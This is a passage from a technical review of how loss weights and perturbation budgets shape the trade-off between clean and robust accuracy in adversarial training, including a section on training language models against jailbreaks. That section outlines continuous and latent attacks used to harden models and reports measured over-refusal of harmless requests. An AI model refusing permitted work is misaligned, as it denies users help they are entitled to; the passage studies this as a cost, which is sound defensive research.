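Between weights of 0.1 and 1, the network gained about 4.2 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it lost, but only about 1.1 between weights of 1 and 5. The last step, from 4 to 5, lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.4, which is little more than the reported spread of 0.2 to 0.3 points. The rise from 2.3 to 3.5 in the middle of the column is probably chance too, since it depends on a difference in clean accuracy of only 0.9 points.

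An exchange rate is useful because it converts directly into a decision. If a known share p of inputs is under attack, a step that gains r robust points per clean point lost raises overall accuracy when

p > 1/(1 + r)

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 is worthwhile when more than 19% of inputs are under attack. The threshold is 34% for the step from 1 to 2, 61% for the step from 3 to 4, and 75% for the step from 4 to 5. A developer who considers a successful attack three times as bad as an ordinary mistake can multiply r by 3 before using the formula, which lowers the threshold for the last step to about 50%.

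On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 in the same method lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16% and raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65%, a gain of about 18 points for each point lost. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because MNIST is an easier task. Almost all of the gain came by a weight of 2, so there was little reason to go higher, though doing so did little harm.

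### How 6 became the usual value

Zhang and colleagues concluded from these results that TRADES is "not very sensitive" to the weight and that values from 1 to 10 give both high robustness and high accuracy. This is true in that training worked at every value they tried. But raising the weight from 1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 6.0, and differences of that size can easily change which method looks better in a comparison.

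In their main experiments they used weights of 1 and 6, the second of which is outside the range in their table. On WRN-34-10, a much larger network, raising the weight from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised robust accuracy from 49.14% to 56.61%. That is a gain of 2.0 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, compared with 1.1 for the ResNet-18 between weights of 1 and 5. The trade-off was more favorable on the larger network, so developers who sweep the weight on a small network to save time should check the result on the final one.

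The exchange rate also depends on the attack used for testing. Under L-BFGS, a weaker attack, the network with weight 1 scored 84.41% and the network with weight 6 scored 81.58%. Someone who tested only with L-BFGS would conclude that the higher weight reduced both clean and robust accuracy, but the attack changed so few answers that the scores mostly reflected clean accuracy. The estimate of 56.61% for the network with weight 6 was also too high, since the TRADES code page lists its accuracy under AutoAttack as 53.08%.

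The value 6 has since become a convention. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, used it for TRADES in all its experiments, citing the original recommendation for CIFAR-10. Using a published value makes results easier to compare across papers, but 6 may not suit a new dataset, network or budget.

A weight also does not carry over from one loss to another. *D2R* (2025) trains with two robustness penalties of its own and settles on weights of 30 and 20. With the second weight at 1, raising the first from 0 to 30 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.35% to 85.87% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.80% to 53.87%. A weight of 30 therefore affected clean accuracy less than a weight of 5 did in the TRADES sweep. Robust accuracy rose by only about 0.4 points for each point of clean accuracy lost.

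Robust accuracy can peak at an intermediate loss weight. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) describes networks that also estimate their own uncertainty, and varies the weight of a term that regularizes those estimates. Higher weights tended to help on clean and randomly corrupted images, but accuracy under AutoAttack was best at intermediate values, which a sweep of only the lowest and highest weights would have missed.

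### A weight sweep on text

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative when an attacker could replace any word with a similar one. A typical review has about 10³¹ possible variants, too many to try, so they trained on an upper bound on the loss.

To compute this limit, they take each number in a word's embedding and find its smallest and largest value among the allowed replacements. They then work out the range of possible values after each layer of the network, up to the final loss. The true worst-case loss cannot be higher than the top of that last range. The same calculation can certify a prediction, by showing that no combination of replacements changes it. The training objective is

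(1 − κ) × clean loss + κ × upper limit on the worst-case loss

so κ plays the role of w. An ordinary convolutional network had 89% clean accuracy and 7.9% accuracy under an attack that searches for harmful replacements. The robust version had 81% and 75.0%, and was certified correct on 74.2% of reviews. It gained about 8 robust points for each clean point it lost, a much better rate than any in the TRADES sweep, partly because the ordinary network started with almost no robustness.

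Jia and colleagues varied the final value of κ from 0.01 to 1 and plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under attack on 1,000 development reviews, so they didn't use the test set to choose κ. They did the same for augmentation with random replacements, using between 1 and 64 altered copies of each review. Each copy counts as much as the original, so this is roughly like varying α from 1 to 64. Augmentation made the network somewhat more robust but never came close to training with κ. With four copies, its accuracy under attack was 35.2%. A higher weight may not make up for training on the wrong kind of perturbation.

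They also tested whether this method benefits from raising the noise and the weight gradually during training. Starting with the full set of replacements, instead of expanding it step by step, lowered certified accuracy by 5 points. Holding the weight κ fixed from the start did no harm and may have helped.

### Separate classes for attacked images

Levi and Kontorovich (2023), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, changed the labels instead of the penalty. Their network learns 20 classes for CIFAR-10, such as "clean cat" and "attacked cat", and either answer counts as "cat" when the network is in use. The robustness weight multiplies the loss on the attacked classes. These are selected results for a WRN-34-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack:

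| Weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.8 | 18.4 |
| 0.5 | 95.7 | 34.6 |
| 1 | 95.0 | 40.1 |
| 2 | 93.5 | 43.0 |
| 4 | 93.2 | 44.5 |
| 8 | 92.6 | 45.9 |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 gained 12 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, and raising it from 1 to 8 gained 2.4. Both ratios are higher than those of TRADES, but the method covers a different part of the trade-off curve. Even at a weight of 8, it was 7 points less robust than the TRADES network with weight 6, and 8 points more accurate on clean images. Levi and Kontorovich found that lowering the weight of TRADES could not match their method's clean accuracy without losing almost all robustness. A developer who needs clean accuracy above 90% might therefore gain more from changing the objective than from adjusting its weight.

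At weights of 0.5 and below, the network was more accurate on clean images than an ordinary network trained with the same settings, which scored 95.43%. As with small amounts of random noise, a little robustness training seems to have improved clean accuracy.

Training became unstable when the weight went above 10. Levi and Kontorovich attribute this to the heavy emphasis on attacked classes, which keep changing as the attack adapts to the network. Raising the weight gradually helped to some extent. If their loss was not divided by the total weight, larger parameter updates may also have contributed, which could be checked simply by lowering the learning rate. They also report that TRADES failed to produce robust networks when its weight was below 0.1. A sweep should extend far enough in both directions to show where training stops working.

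### Weight and budget together

Plain adversarial training has no clean loss, so it has no weight to adjust, but changing its perturbation budget can have a similar effect. Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 at budgets slightly above 8/255 and tested them all at 8/255 with a set of strong attacks. The last two columns show results for networks also trained on 500,000 unlabelled images.

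| Method and training budget | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| Adversarial training, 8.8/255 | 82.13 | 51.65 | 90.16 | 58.72 |
| Adversarial training, 9.6/255 | 83.60 | 51.81 | 89.39 | 58.77 |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |
| TRADES, 8.8/255 | 82.93 | 52.80 | 86.86 | 59.21 |
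| TRADES, 9.6/255 | 81.85 | 52.50 | 85.79 | 58.64 |

Changing the perturbation budget alone gave plain adversarial training trade-offs comparable to those of TRADES. Without extra images, adversarial training at 9.6/255 gave almost the same result as TRADES at 8/255. The difference is too small to distinguish them, since ten runs of adversarial training at 8/255 had a standard deviation of 0.23 points for robust accuracy and 1.20 for clean accuracy. With extra images, TRADES at 8/255 had 0.7 points higher robust accuracy and 1.0 point lower clean accuracy than adversarial training at 9.6/255.

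The best budget for TRADES depended on whether training used extra images. Without them, 8.8/255 was slightly better than 8/255 on clean images and 0.9 points better under attack. With them, every increase made both scores worse. Gowal and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help TRADES less reliably because it already manages the trade-off through its weight. A larger budget also lets the attack find copies with a larger divergence, so the penalty has more influence even at the same weight. TRADES at 9.6/255 might have done better with a lower weight, but this experiment varied only the budget.

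Sweeping one setting while holding the other fixed can miss the best pair. Suppose these invented numbers are the average of clean and perturbed accuracy on a validation set:

| Noise rate | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84 | 86 | 87 |
| 10% | 86 | 87 | 86 |
| 20% | 89 | 86 | 83 |

A developer who starts at a noise rate of 10% and tries all three weights will choose α = 1. Trying all three noise rates at α = 1 then gives 10% again. The best score in both sweeps is 87, but a noise rate of 20% with α = 0.5 scores 89. The developer would have to raise the noise rate and lower the weight at the same time to find it. Patterns like this are plausible because raising one setting can partly make up for lowering the other, so good pairs tend to lie along a diagonal of the grid.

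Varying both settings in a grid avoids the problem. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (2019) varied the budget and the share of attacked images in each batch together, on MNIST and SVHN. It plotted clean accuracy and robust accuracy as surfaces over the grid, making it easy to see where one can rise without much loss in the other. The 48 combinations that Namysl and colleagues tried for each objective served the same purpose for text.

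Searching a full grid of budgets and weights takes a lot of compute. One of Gowal and colleagues' smaller networks took about an hour and a half to train on 32 processor cores built for machine learning, so a grid of five budgets and five weights with two runs each would take about 75 hours on the same hardware. Searching a coarse grid with three values of each setting, then a finer one around the best pair, takes fewer runs.

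### Lower the weight or the budget?

Someone who wants more clean accuracy can lower either the weight or the training budget. No experiment described here compares the two directly, but the TRADES sweep and Hou and Liu's sweep of training budgets allow a rough comparison. Both used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a 20-step PGD test attack with a budget of about 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
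|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2/255 | 91.11 | 28.68 |
| TRADES, full budget, weight 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| Adversarial training, 4/255 | 88.51 | 36.57 |
| TRADES, full budget, weight 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 84.07 | 43.10 |
| TRADES, full budget, weight 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |

TRADES with a reduced weight was better on both measures in the middle and at the robust end, and the two methods were about equal at the clean end. This suggests keeping the full budget and lowering the weight, unless very little robustness is needed. However, the two studies trained their networks differently, and the gap between the methods at 8/255 is much larger here than in Gowal and colleagues' experiments, so some of the advantage probably comes from other training choices.

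The loss that the training attack maximizes also affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues kept plain adversarial training at 8/255 but had the attack maximize the KL divergence instead of the ordinary loss. Without extra images, clean accuracy rose from 84.85% to 88.21% and robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 48.53%. This choice, which many papers would mention only in passing, changed clean accuracy more than either increase in the budget did.

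Other settings can improve robustness without lowering clean accuracy. Averaging the network's parameters over recent training steps raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to as much as 52.31%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 84.9%. With the extra images, changing the ratio of labelled to unlabelled images in each batch from 5:5 to 3:7 raised robust accuracy by 0.95 points and left clean accuracy at about 91%. In the TRADES sweep, raising the weight from 4 to 5 improved robust accuracy by less than half as much and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points. It makes sense to tune such settings before sweeping the weight, because they can change which weight is best.

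### Setting the balance after training

Ordinary adversarial training produces one balance between clean and robust accuracy for each loss weight and attack strength, as *Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (2023) points out. Changing the balance later requires retraining the network. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020) avoids this by giving the network the loss weight as an input.

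*A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-off* (Kundu, Pedram and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained on the objective (1 − w)L + wL̃, with several values of w taken from a list. The network adjusts its features to w in the same way as Hou and Liu's network adjusts them to the budget. After training, the user can set w to 0 for the best clean accuracy, to 1 for the most robustness, or to something in between.

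The developers still have to choose the list of training weights. Kundu and colleagues found that, with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, changing the list shifted clean accuracy by up to 11 points and robust accuracy by up to 22 points. Someone who adopts the method to avoid choosing a weight may have to search for a good list instead.

Their own method, FLOAT, trains only at the two ends. Half of each batch is clean images, which pass through the network's ordinary parameters, and the other half is attacked images, which pass through the same parameters with random noise added. The network learns how much noise to add in each layer, and the two halves count equally in the loss. Each half also has its own normalization layers, because the features of clean and attacked images can have quite different averages and spreads.

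After training, the user multiplies the added noise by a number between 0 and 1. Kundu and colleagues got the idea from a test on a smaller network with noisy parameters, where reducing the noise raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. Across several datasets and networks, FLOAT trained up to 1.43 times as fast as the once-for-all method and improved accuracy by up to about 6 points on clean images and 10 points on attacked ones. Typical gains are smaller. FLOAT never trains at settings between 0 and 1, so developers who plan to use one should test it separately.

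As with the budget input, adjusting the weight after training helps most when the user can tell that the risk of attack has changed. Otherwise the user has to keep one setting, and an ordinary network trained at that weight is simpler and may well be more accurate.

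## Noise and robustness weights in language models

A large language model is pretrained on a huge amount of text, much of it containing typos, so it may cope with them without noise training. Developers should measure how much accuracy a model loses on noisy text before they choose a noise rate. However, researchers still train models on perturbed inputs to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. In this training, the perturbation budget and loss weight can determine whether the model remains useful.

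### Typos without noise training

*Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) compares four translation systems. The OPUS models are small, with 74 to 235 million parameters, and each translates one language pair. NLLB has 3.3 billion parameters and covers 202 languages. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model tuned for translation, and GPT-3.5 is an older general-purpose model from OpenAI.

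Peters and Martins put one typing error into 10% to 100% of the words in a standard test set, using one kind of error at a time. They scored the translations with COMET, a network that compares a translation with the clean source and a human translation. They then fitted a straight line to the losses, whose slope estimates how many points a system would lose if every word contained an error. For English to French, the results were:

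| System | Clean score | Loss, swapped letters | Loss, dropped letters | Loss, wrong keys | Loss, doubled letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | 71.0 | 64.3 | 73.4 | 47.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 25.1 | 3.6 |
| Tower | 88.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 27.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 1.3 |

The systems score within about a point of each other on clean text, but swapped letters lower OPUS's score 16 times as much as GPT-3.5's. None of the three open systems was trained with a method designed for robustness. OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-3.5.

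Size explains only part of the difference. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters handled swapped letters about as well as the larger one, while M2M, another multilingual model of similar size, did almost as badly as OPUS. Typos also make every system's tokenizer split words into more tokens. When every English word contained a mistyped letter, the average number of tokens per word rose from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5, the stronger model, evidently copes much better with words split this way.

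Real text usually has far fewer errors than these tests. In one collection of Reddit posts, about 2.2% of English words are misspelled. At that rate, the slopes for swapped letters imply a loss of 1.5 points for OPUS and 0.1 for GPT-3.5, so noise training could barely improve the stronger model's score on such text. Correcting the spelling before translation is a risky substitute. It raised OPUS's score by more than 40 points on heavily damaged text, but lowered every system's score by at least a point on the Reddit posts.

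Other tasks leave more room for improvement. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that the scores of instruction-tuned Gemma models on maths problems in several languages fell from about 48 to 33 at a typo rate of 40%. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that typos in up to 16 tokens (words or word pieces) reduced the accuracy of larger models, but less than that of smaller ones.

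### Fine-tuning on clean and noisy text

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) studied how fine-tuning affects typed decision models, which read a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. Brom could fine-tune Laya because its weights are open, whereas Jev is available only through its vendor's interface. The task was to identify what a user wants, such as a weather forecast, from a short request.

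The mixed noise in the table combines typos with swapped words, missing punctuation and missing accents. Each percentage in the column headings is the share of words with typos.

| Language | Model | Clean | Typos, 10% | Mixed, 10% | Mixed, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Jev | 95.0 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.4 |
| Portuguese | Laya, as released | 73.2 | 68.6 | 64.6 | 63.6 |
| Portuguese | Laya, fine-tuned | 97.3 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 93.0 |
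| English | Jev | 96.1 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| English | Laya, as released | 81.6 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 72.6 |
| English | Laya, fine-tuned | 97.3 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 91.6 |

Fine-tuning on clean text greatly improved Laya on noisy text too. It put Laya ahead of Jev by 2.3 points on clean Portuguese and 1.2 on clean English. On noisy text, results ranged from a 0.5-point lead for Laya to a 2.7-point lead for Jev, so a buyer who tested only clean requests could choose the wrong model.

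Noise also made the models' confidence scores less reliable. Software can let a model act alone when its confidence is above a threshold and send the remaining cases to a person. Brom used clean requests to choose thresholds at which at least 95% of the automatic decisions should be right, and repeated this with 1,000 different samples. The thresholds worked on other clean requests. But in 11 of 12 conditions with typos or mixed noise, fine-tuned Laya missed the target with at least 95% of the thresholds. Jev missed it with 13% to 81% of the thresholds in 9 of the 12 conditions.

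Laya's overall accuracy may explain why it failed so consistently. On clean requests its accuracy is 97.3%, so a threshold can accept nearly every request and still meet a 95% target. With 10% mixed noise its accuracy falls to 93.9%, below the target. High confidence also gives little protection against a badly placed typo. A search for the most harmful single typo changed fine-tuned Laya's decision on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests. Among the changed decisions, the median probability before the typos was 0.9999. Developers therefore need to choose thresholds on text with realistic noise.

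Brom then fine-tuned Laya with noise in half of the training requests. Averaged over three seeds, accuracy under 10% mixed noise was 1.6 points higher in Portuguese and 0.8 points higher in English than after the same training without noise. In Portuguese, noise training recovered about half of the accuracy lost to noise. Clean accuracy rose by 0.3 points in both languages, which could be chance. Brom tested only this share of noisy requests, so the best share remains unknown.

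*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares several noise rates but tests the models only on clean text. The table shows results for two of its three models, Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The scores are accuracy for sentiment, F1 for question answering and BLEU for translation.

| Task | Model | No typos in training | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
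| Sentiment | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| Sentiment | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 94.0 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| Question answering | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| Question answering | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 83.7 |
| Translation | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 45.3 | 45.4 | 44.5 |
| Translation | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 53.1 | 51.7 | 52.0 |

The changes range from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 2.0, with no steady trend. The study repeated training with other seeds only in the wrong-label experiments, so many of these differences may be chance. The percentages in the headings seem to be the share of training examples with typos, and each of those had errors in about 10% of its words, so even the 40% setting would have damaged only about 4% of all words. The study shows that this much noise does little harm to accuracy on clean text, but it doesn't show whether the noise helps on noisy text.

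### Training against jailbreaks

In safety fine-tuning, the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests under attack corresponds to perturbed accuracy, and its usefulness on harmless requests corresponds to clean accuracy. The most visible loss of usefulness is over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests.

Adversarial training needs a new attack at each training step, and attacks that search over actual words are slow. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) calculated that R2D2, an earlier word-search method, needs 2,570 passes through the network to produce one attacked example. Their method needs 20 because it changes the embeddings of the words instead of the words themselves, and an attack can adjust embeddings gradually, as PGD adjusts pixels.

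Each training example contains a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The attack takes 10 steps that make the harmful answer more likely, and may move each embedding by at most ε. Training then lowers this loss:

0.5 × [−log p(refusal)] + 0.5 × log p(harmful answer) + 1.0 × (ordinary loss on harmless conversations)

The first two terms use the perturbed request. The budget ε limits the attack, and the weights on these two terms, relative to the third, correspond to α. The second term can fall without limit because the logarithm of a probability has no minimum. In early experiments it tended to dominate the loss, and when it fell too far, models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added a cutoff beyond which lowering the term barely reduces the loss.

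In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers pass to one another. They expected this to work better than perturbing embeddings because activations represent more abstract features. Their attack perturbs four layers, each with its own limit on the perturbation's size, and they chose the limit with sweeps.

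The penalty used to keep Llama-3 useful was the KL divergence between the original and new models' outputs on harmless conversations. Its formula resembles the stability penalty, but it compares two models on the same clean input, so raising its weight favours clean performance over robustness.

Two methods from 2026 try to cover more kinds of attack. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to write varied harmful prompts, then perturbed the prompts' embeddings. They set ε to infinity to avoid tuning it, so the number and size of the attack steps limit the perturbation. They tuned the settings on an existing method and reused them for their own, which, if anything, favours the existing method in a comparison.

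In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained against 64 perturbations at once. Each perturbation has to cause a large change in a later layer, and the changes have to differ from one another. Earlier methods usually push the model towards one fixed harmful answer, which exposes it to a narrower range of failures.

### Sweeps of budget and weight

Xhonneux and colleagues varied the settings of a second method, CAPO, which needs no harmless training data. CAPO trains the new model so that, under attack, its odds of giving the refusal rather than the harmful answer are e^(1/(2β)) times the original model's odds without an attack. This factor is 2.7 at β = 0.5 and 7.4 at β = 0.25, so a smaller β requires a larger change and works like a larger robustness weight.

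They trained seven versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Lowering β from 0.5 towards 0 made an automated attack much less effective, raising its loss from 0.8 to 6.1. But it also reduced the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 38% to 25%. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would also score about 25%.

A larger ε also made the model more robust and less useful, according to the paper's main text. The appendix describes the opposite trend for ε, probably by mistake. At the most robust end of the sweep, the model had no measurable usefulness.

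Chen and colleagues swept the perturbation strength on Qwen2.5-7B and found that robustness improved greatly between strengths of 5 and 15. Above 15, jailbreaks worked slightly better again, over-refusal rose and the quality of ordinary answers fell. They used a strength of only 1.5 for Llama-3 and Mistral. The strength is an absolute length, and the typical size of activations probably differs between models. Xhonneux and colleagues reduced this problem by setting ε relative to the average size of a model's embeddings. Chen and colleagues weighted the losses on harmful and harmless requests equally and did not sweep that weight.

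Some methods have more than two loss terms. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses up to five weighted terms and no adversarial training. It makes a model's activations on harmful prompts less similar to another model's. The term that pushes the activations apart stops almost all attacks on its own, but at the strength needed for full protection it also damages the answers to harmless requests. The other terms limit that damage. Wertheizer and colleagues found that removing any one term upset the balance between safety and usefulness, so copying only some of the loss weights to a new model is risky.

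### Measuring the clean cost

Multiple-choice tests can miss over-refusal almost completely. Xhonneux and colleagues gave several models MMLU questions and 40 harmless requests such as "Tell me a story". All figures are percentages.

| Model | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | Success of an automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 69.4 | 97.5 | 25 |
| Phi-3-mini, embedding perturbations | 67.3 | 65 | 5 |
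| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 67.2 | 90 | 0 |
| Zephyr, original | 60.3 | 100 | 75 |
| Zephyr with R2D2 | 61.7 | 42.5 | 0 |

The R2D2 model answered only 17 of the 40 harmless requests, although R2D2 training seems to do no harm as measured by MMLU. The two trained versions of Phi-3-mini have almost the same MMLU score, but one refuses far more often than the other.

One reason is that people usually run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks where a user's message begins and ends. A model trained to refuse in conversation may not refuse without the template. Some multiple-choice tests also compare only the probabilities of the listed answers, so a refusal can't affect the score.

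The wording of a request also affects refusals. Even with the chat template, the R2D2 model refused only 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, or about 5%. The harmless requests were phrased as commands, like the harmful requests in its training data, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands, though it would answer the question "Could you please tell me a story?"

Different tests of harmless requests can also give different results. After Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3, it still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones. Chen and colleagues applied the same method to Llama-3, and its refusals rose from 10.0% to 38.4% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound close to harmful. The two groups trained the model separately, so the choice of test may not be the only cause of the difference.

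The next table shows more results from Chen and colleagues. The attack score is the average over seven attacks, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. The last column is the average accuracy on standard benchmarks.

| Model | Training | Attack score | OR-Bench refusals | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 15.7 | 10.0% | 63.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sheshadri and colleagues' method | 6.6 | 38.4% | 61.9 |
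| Llama-3-8B | Hu and colleagues' method | 6.3 | 27.4% | 63.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Chen and colleagues' method | 4.2 | 19.5% | 63.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 50.8 | 1.2% | 58.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Sheshadri and colleagues' method | 12.7 | 4.7% | 56.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Hu and colleagues' method | 10.9 | 3.3% | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Chen and colleagues' method | 5.3 | 4.2% | 57.3 |

Over-refusal depends heavily on the starting model. Sheshadri and colleagues' method raised refusals by 28 points on Llama-3 but by only 3.5 on Mistral, where it also reduced the attack score far more. The newest method has the best balance on Llama-3, but its developers included 1,000 other OR-Bench requests in the training data, which may explain some of its advantage on that test.

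A model's refusal rate can be higher on OR-Bench than among ordinary users because OR-Bench consists of borderline requests. If one harmless request in 50 were as borderline as those in OR-Bench, a 28-percentage-point increase in refusals on OR-Bench would affect about 0.6% of all harmless requests. A service for doctors or security researchers might receive many more borderline requests, so its developers should give them more weight when choosing settings.

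Counting refusals can also miss a model that responds with gibberish. Wertheizer and colleagues found that Circuit Breakers, an earlier defence, made 77% of Llama-3's responses to harmless requests incoherent. Developers who plot a trade-off curve for a chat model should measure the share of harmless requests that get a usable answer. The test should use the chat template and include both ordinary and borderline requests.

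## How arbitrary settings change which method looks better

A comparison of two robust training methods is also a comparison of the settings each one happened to use. Published gains in robust accuracy are often only a point or two, and a setting that neither paper discusses can have a larger effect. Namysl and colleagues openly called their settings "rather arbitrary", but a choice that distorts a comparison is usually harder to spot.

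### Unequal background settings

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings used by 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images, and training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs (passes through the training data). Nine methods used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001.

Weight decay has little to do with the ideas these methods were meant to test. Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with plain adversarial training and changed only this setting. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack from 49.45% to 56.60%, and under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 85.87% to 86.07%, so a developer who tracked only clean accuracy would not have noticed that the lower value made the model less robust.

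They also trained TRADES with two of the three values. Robust accuracy here is under AutoAttack.

| Weight decay | Plain adversarial training, clean | Plain adversarial training, robust | TRADES, clean | TRADES, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 48.72 | 84.50 | 50.94 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 52.19 | 84.04 | 53.83 |

With equal weight decay, TRADES has about 2 points higher robust accuracy than plain adversarial training and about 2 points lower clean accuracy. But if plain adversarial training uses a weight decay of 0.0005 and TRADES uses 0.0002, plain adversarial training is better on both measures. If the values are swapped, TRADES leads by 5.1 points in robust accuracy.

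The moment at which training stops can matter even more. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images rises just after the first scheduled drop in the learning rate and then falls for the rest of training, while the loss on attacked training images keeps improving. On CIFAR-10, their accuracies under PGD were:

| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
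|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| TRADES | 55.9 | 49.4 |

A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved partway through training. The two methods are within a point of each other in both columns, but the best TRADES checkpoint is 7.3 points ahead of the fully trained plain network. That unequal comparison is easy to make, because the published TRADES code stops one epoch after the learning rate drops, while Mądry and colleagues trained for 200 epochs. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone matched the gains of almost all the newer methods. Training to the end also lowered robust accuracy on datasets other than CIFAR-10, by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 points on ImageNet.

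But their conclusion has a similar weakness, because they trained the plain network with a weight decay of 0.0005 and compared it with a published TRADES score obtained with 0.0002. Pang and colleagues showed that TRADES again has higher robust accuracy when both methods use 0.0005.

Less prominent details can also move the scores by a point or more:

- Replacing the usual optimizer with Adam lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 44.04%.
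- Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 without changing the learning rate lowered a WRN-34-10's accuracy under PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%. Raising the learning rate in proportion recovered most of the loss.
- Normalization layers can use either the statistics of the current batch or stored averages while the software creates the training attacks. Using stored averages raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points on six networks and hardly changed robust accuracy.

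Readers can suspect this problem when a paper copies its baseline scores from other papers or lists different settings for different methods. The usual remedy is to retrain every method in the same code with the same background settings.

A setting applied equally to two methods can still change which one looks better. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, introduced ARoW, a variant of TRADES with a larger penalty on the examples that an attack damages most. They compared it with HAT, another variant, both with and without averaging the network's parameters over the later part of training. HAT had the higher accuracy under AutoAttack without averaging (53.38% against 52.95%), but ARoW had the higher accuracy with it (55.21% against 54.63%). Averaging raised the scores of both methods but lowered that of a third,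 MART, from 50.95% to 48.94%.

New methods often also include techniques that aren't part of the new idea. ARoW, for example, uses label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct label. In the main comparison, ARoW led ordinary TRADES by 1.8 points on clean images and 0.8 under AutoAttack. When Yang, Kong and Kim added label smoothing to TRADES, those leads shrank to 1.3 and 0.5. ARoW's new penalty still seems to help, but by less than it appeared to in the main comparison. Giving the baseline all the same additional techniques is an easy way to check for this.

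### Untuned baselines

A baseline can share every background setting and still do badly because its own perturbation budget or loss weight doesn't suit the task. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that gives each training image its own perturbation budget and enlarges that budget until the attack reaches the decision boundary. One test was to detect COVID-19 in 400 lung scans. The budgets in this table limit the total length of the change to each image.

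| Training method | Clean | Test at 1 | Test at 5 | Test at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMA | 91.25 | 90.25 | 83.25 | 57.00 |
| Adversarial training, budget 10 | 93.50 | 92.25 | 83.50 | 53.50 |
| Adversarial training, budget 20 | 95.25 | 25.50 | 21.50 | 22.50 |

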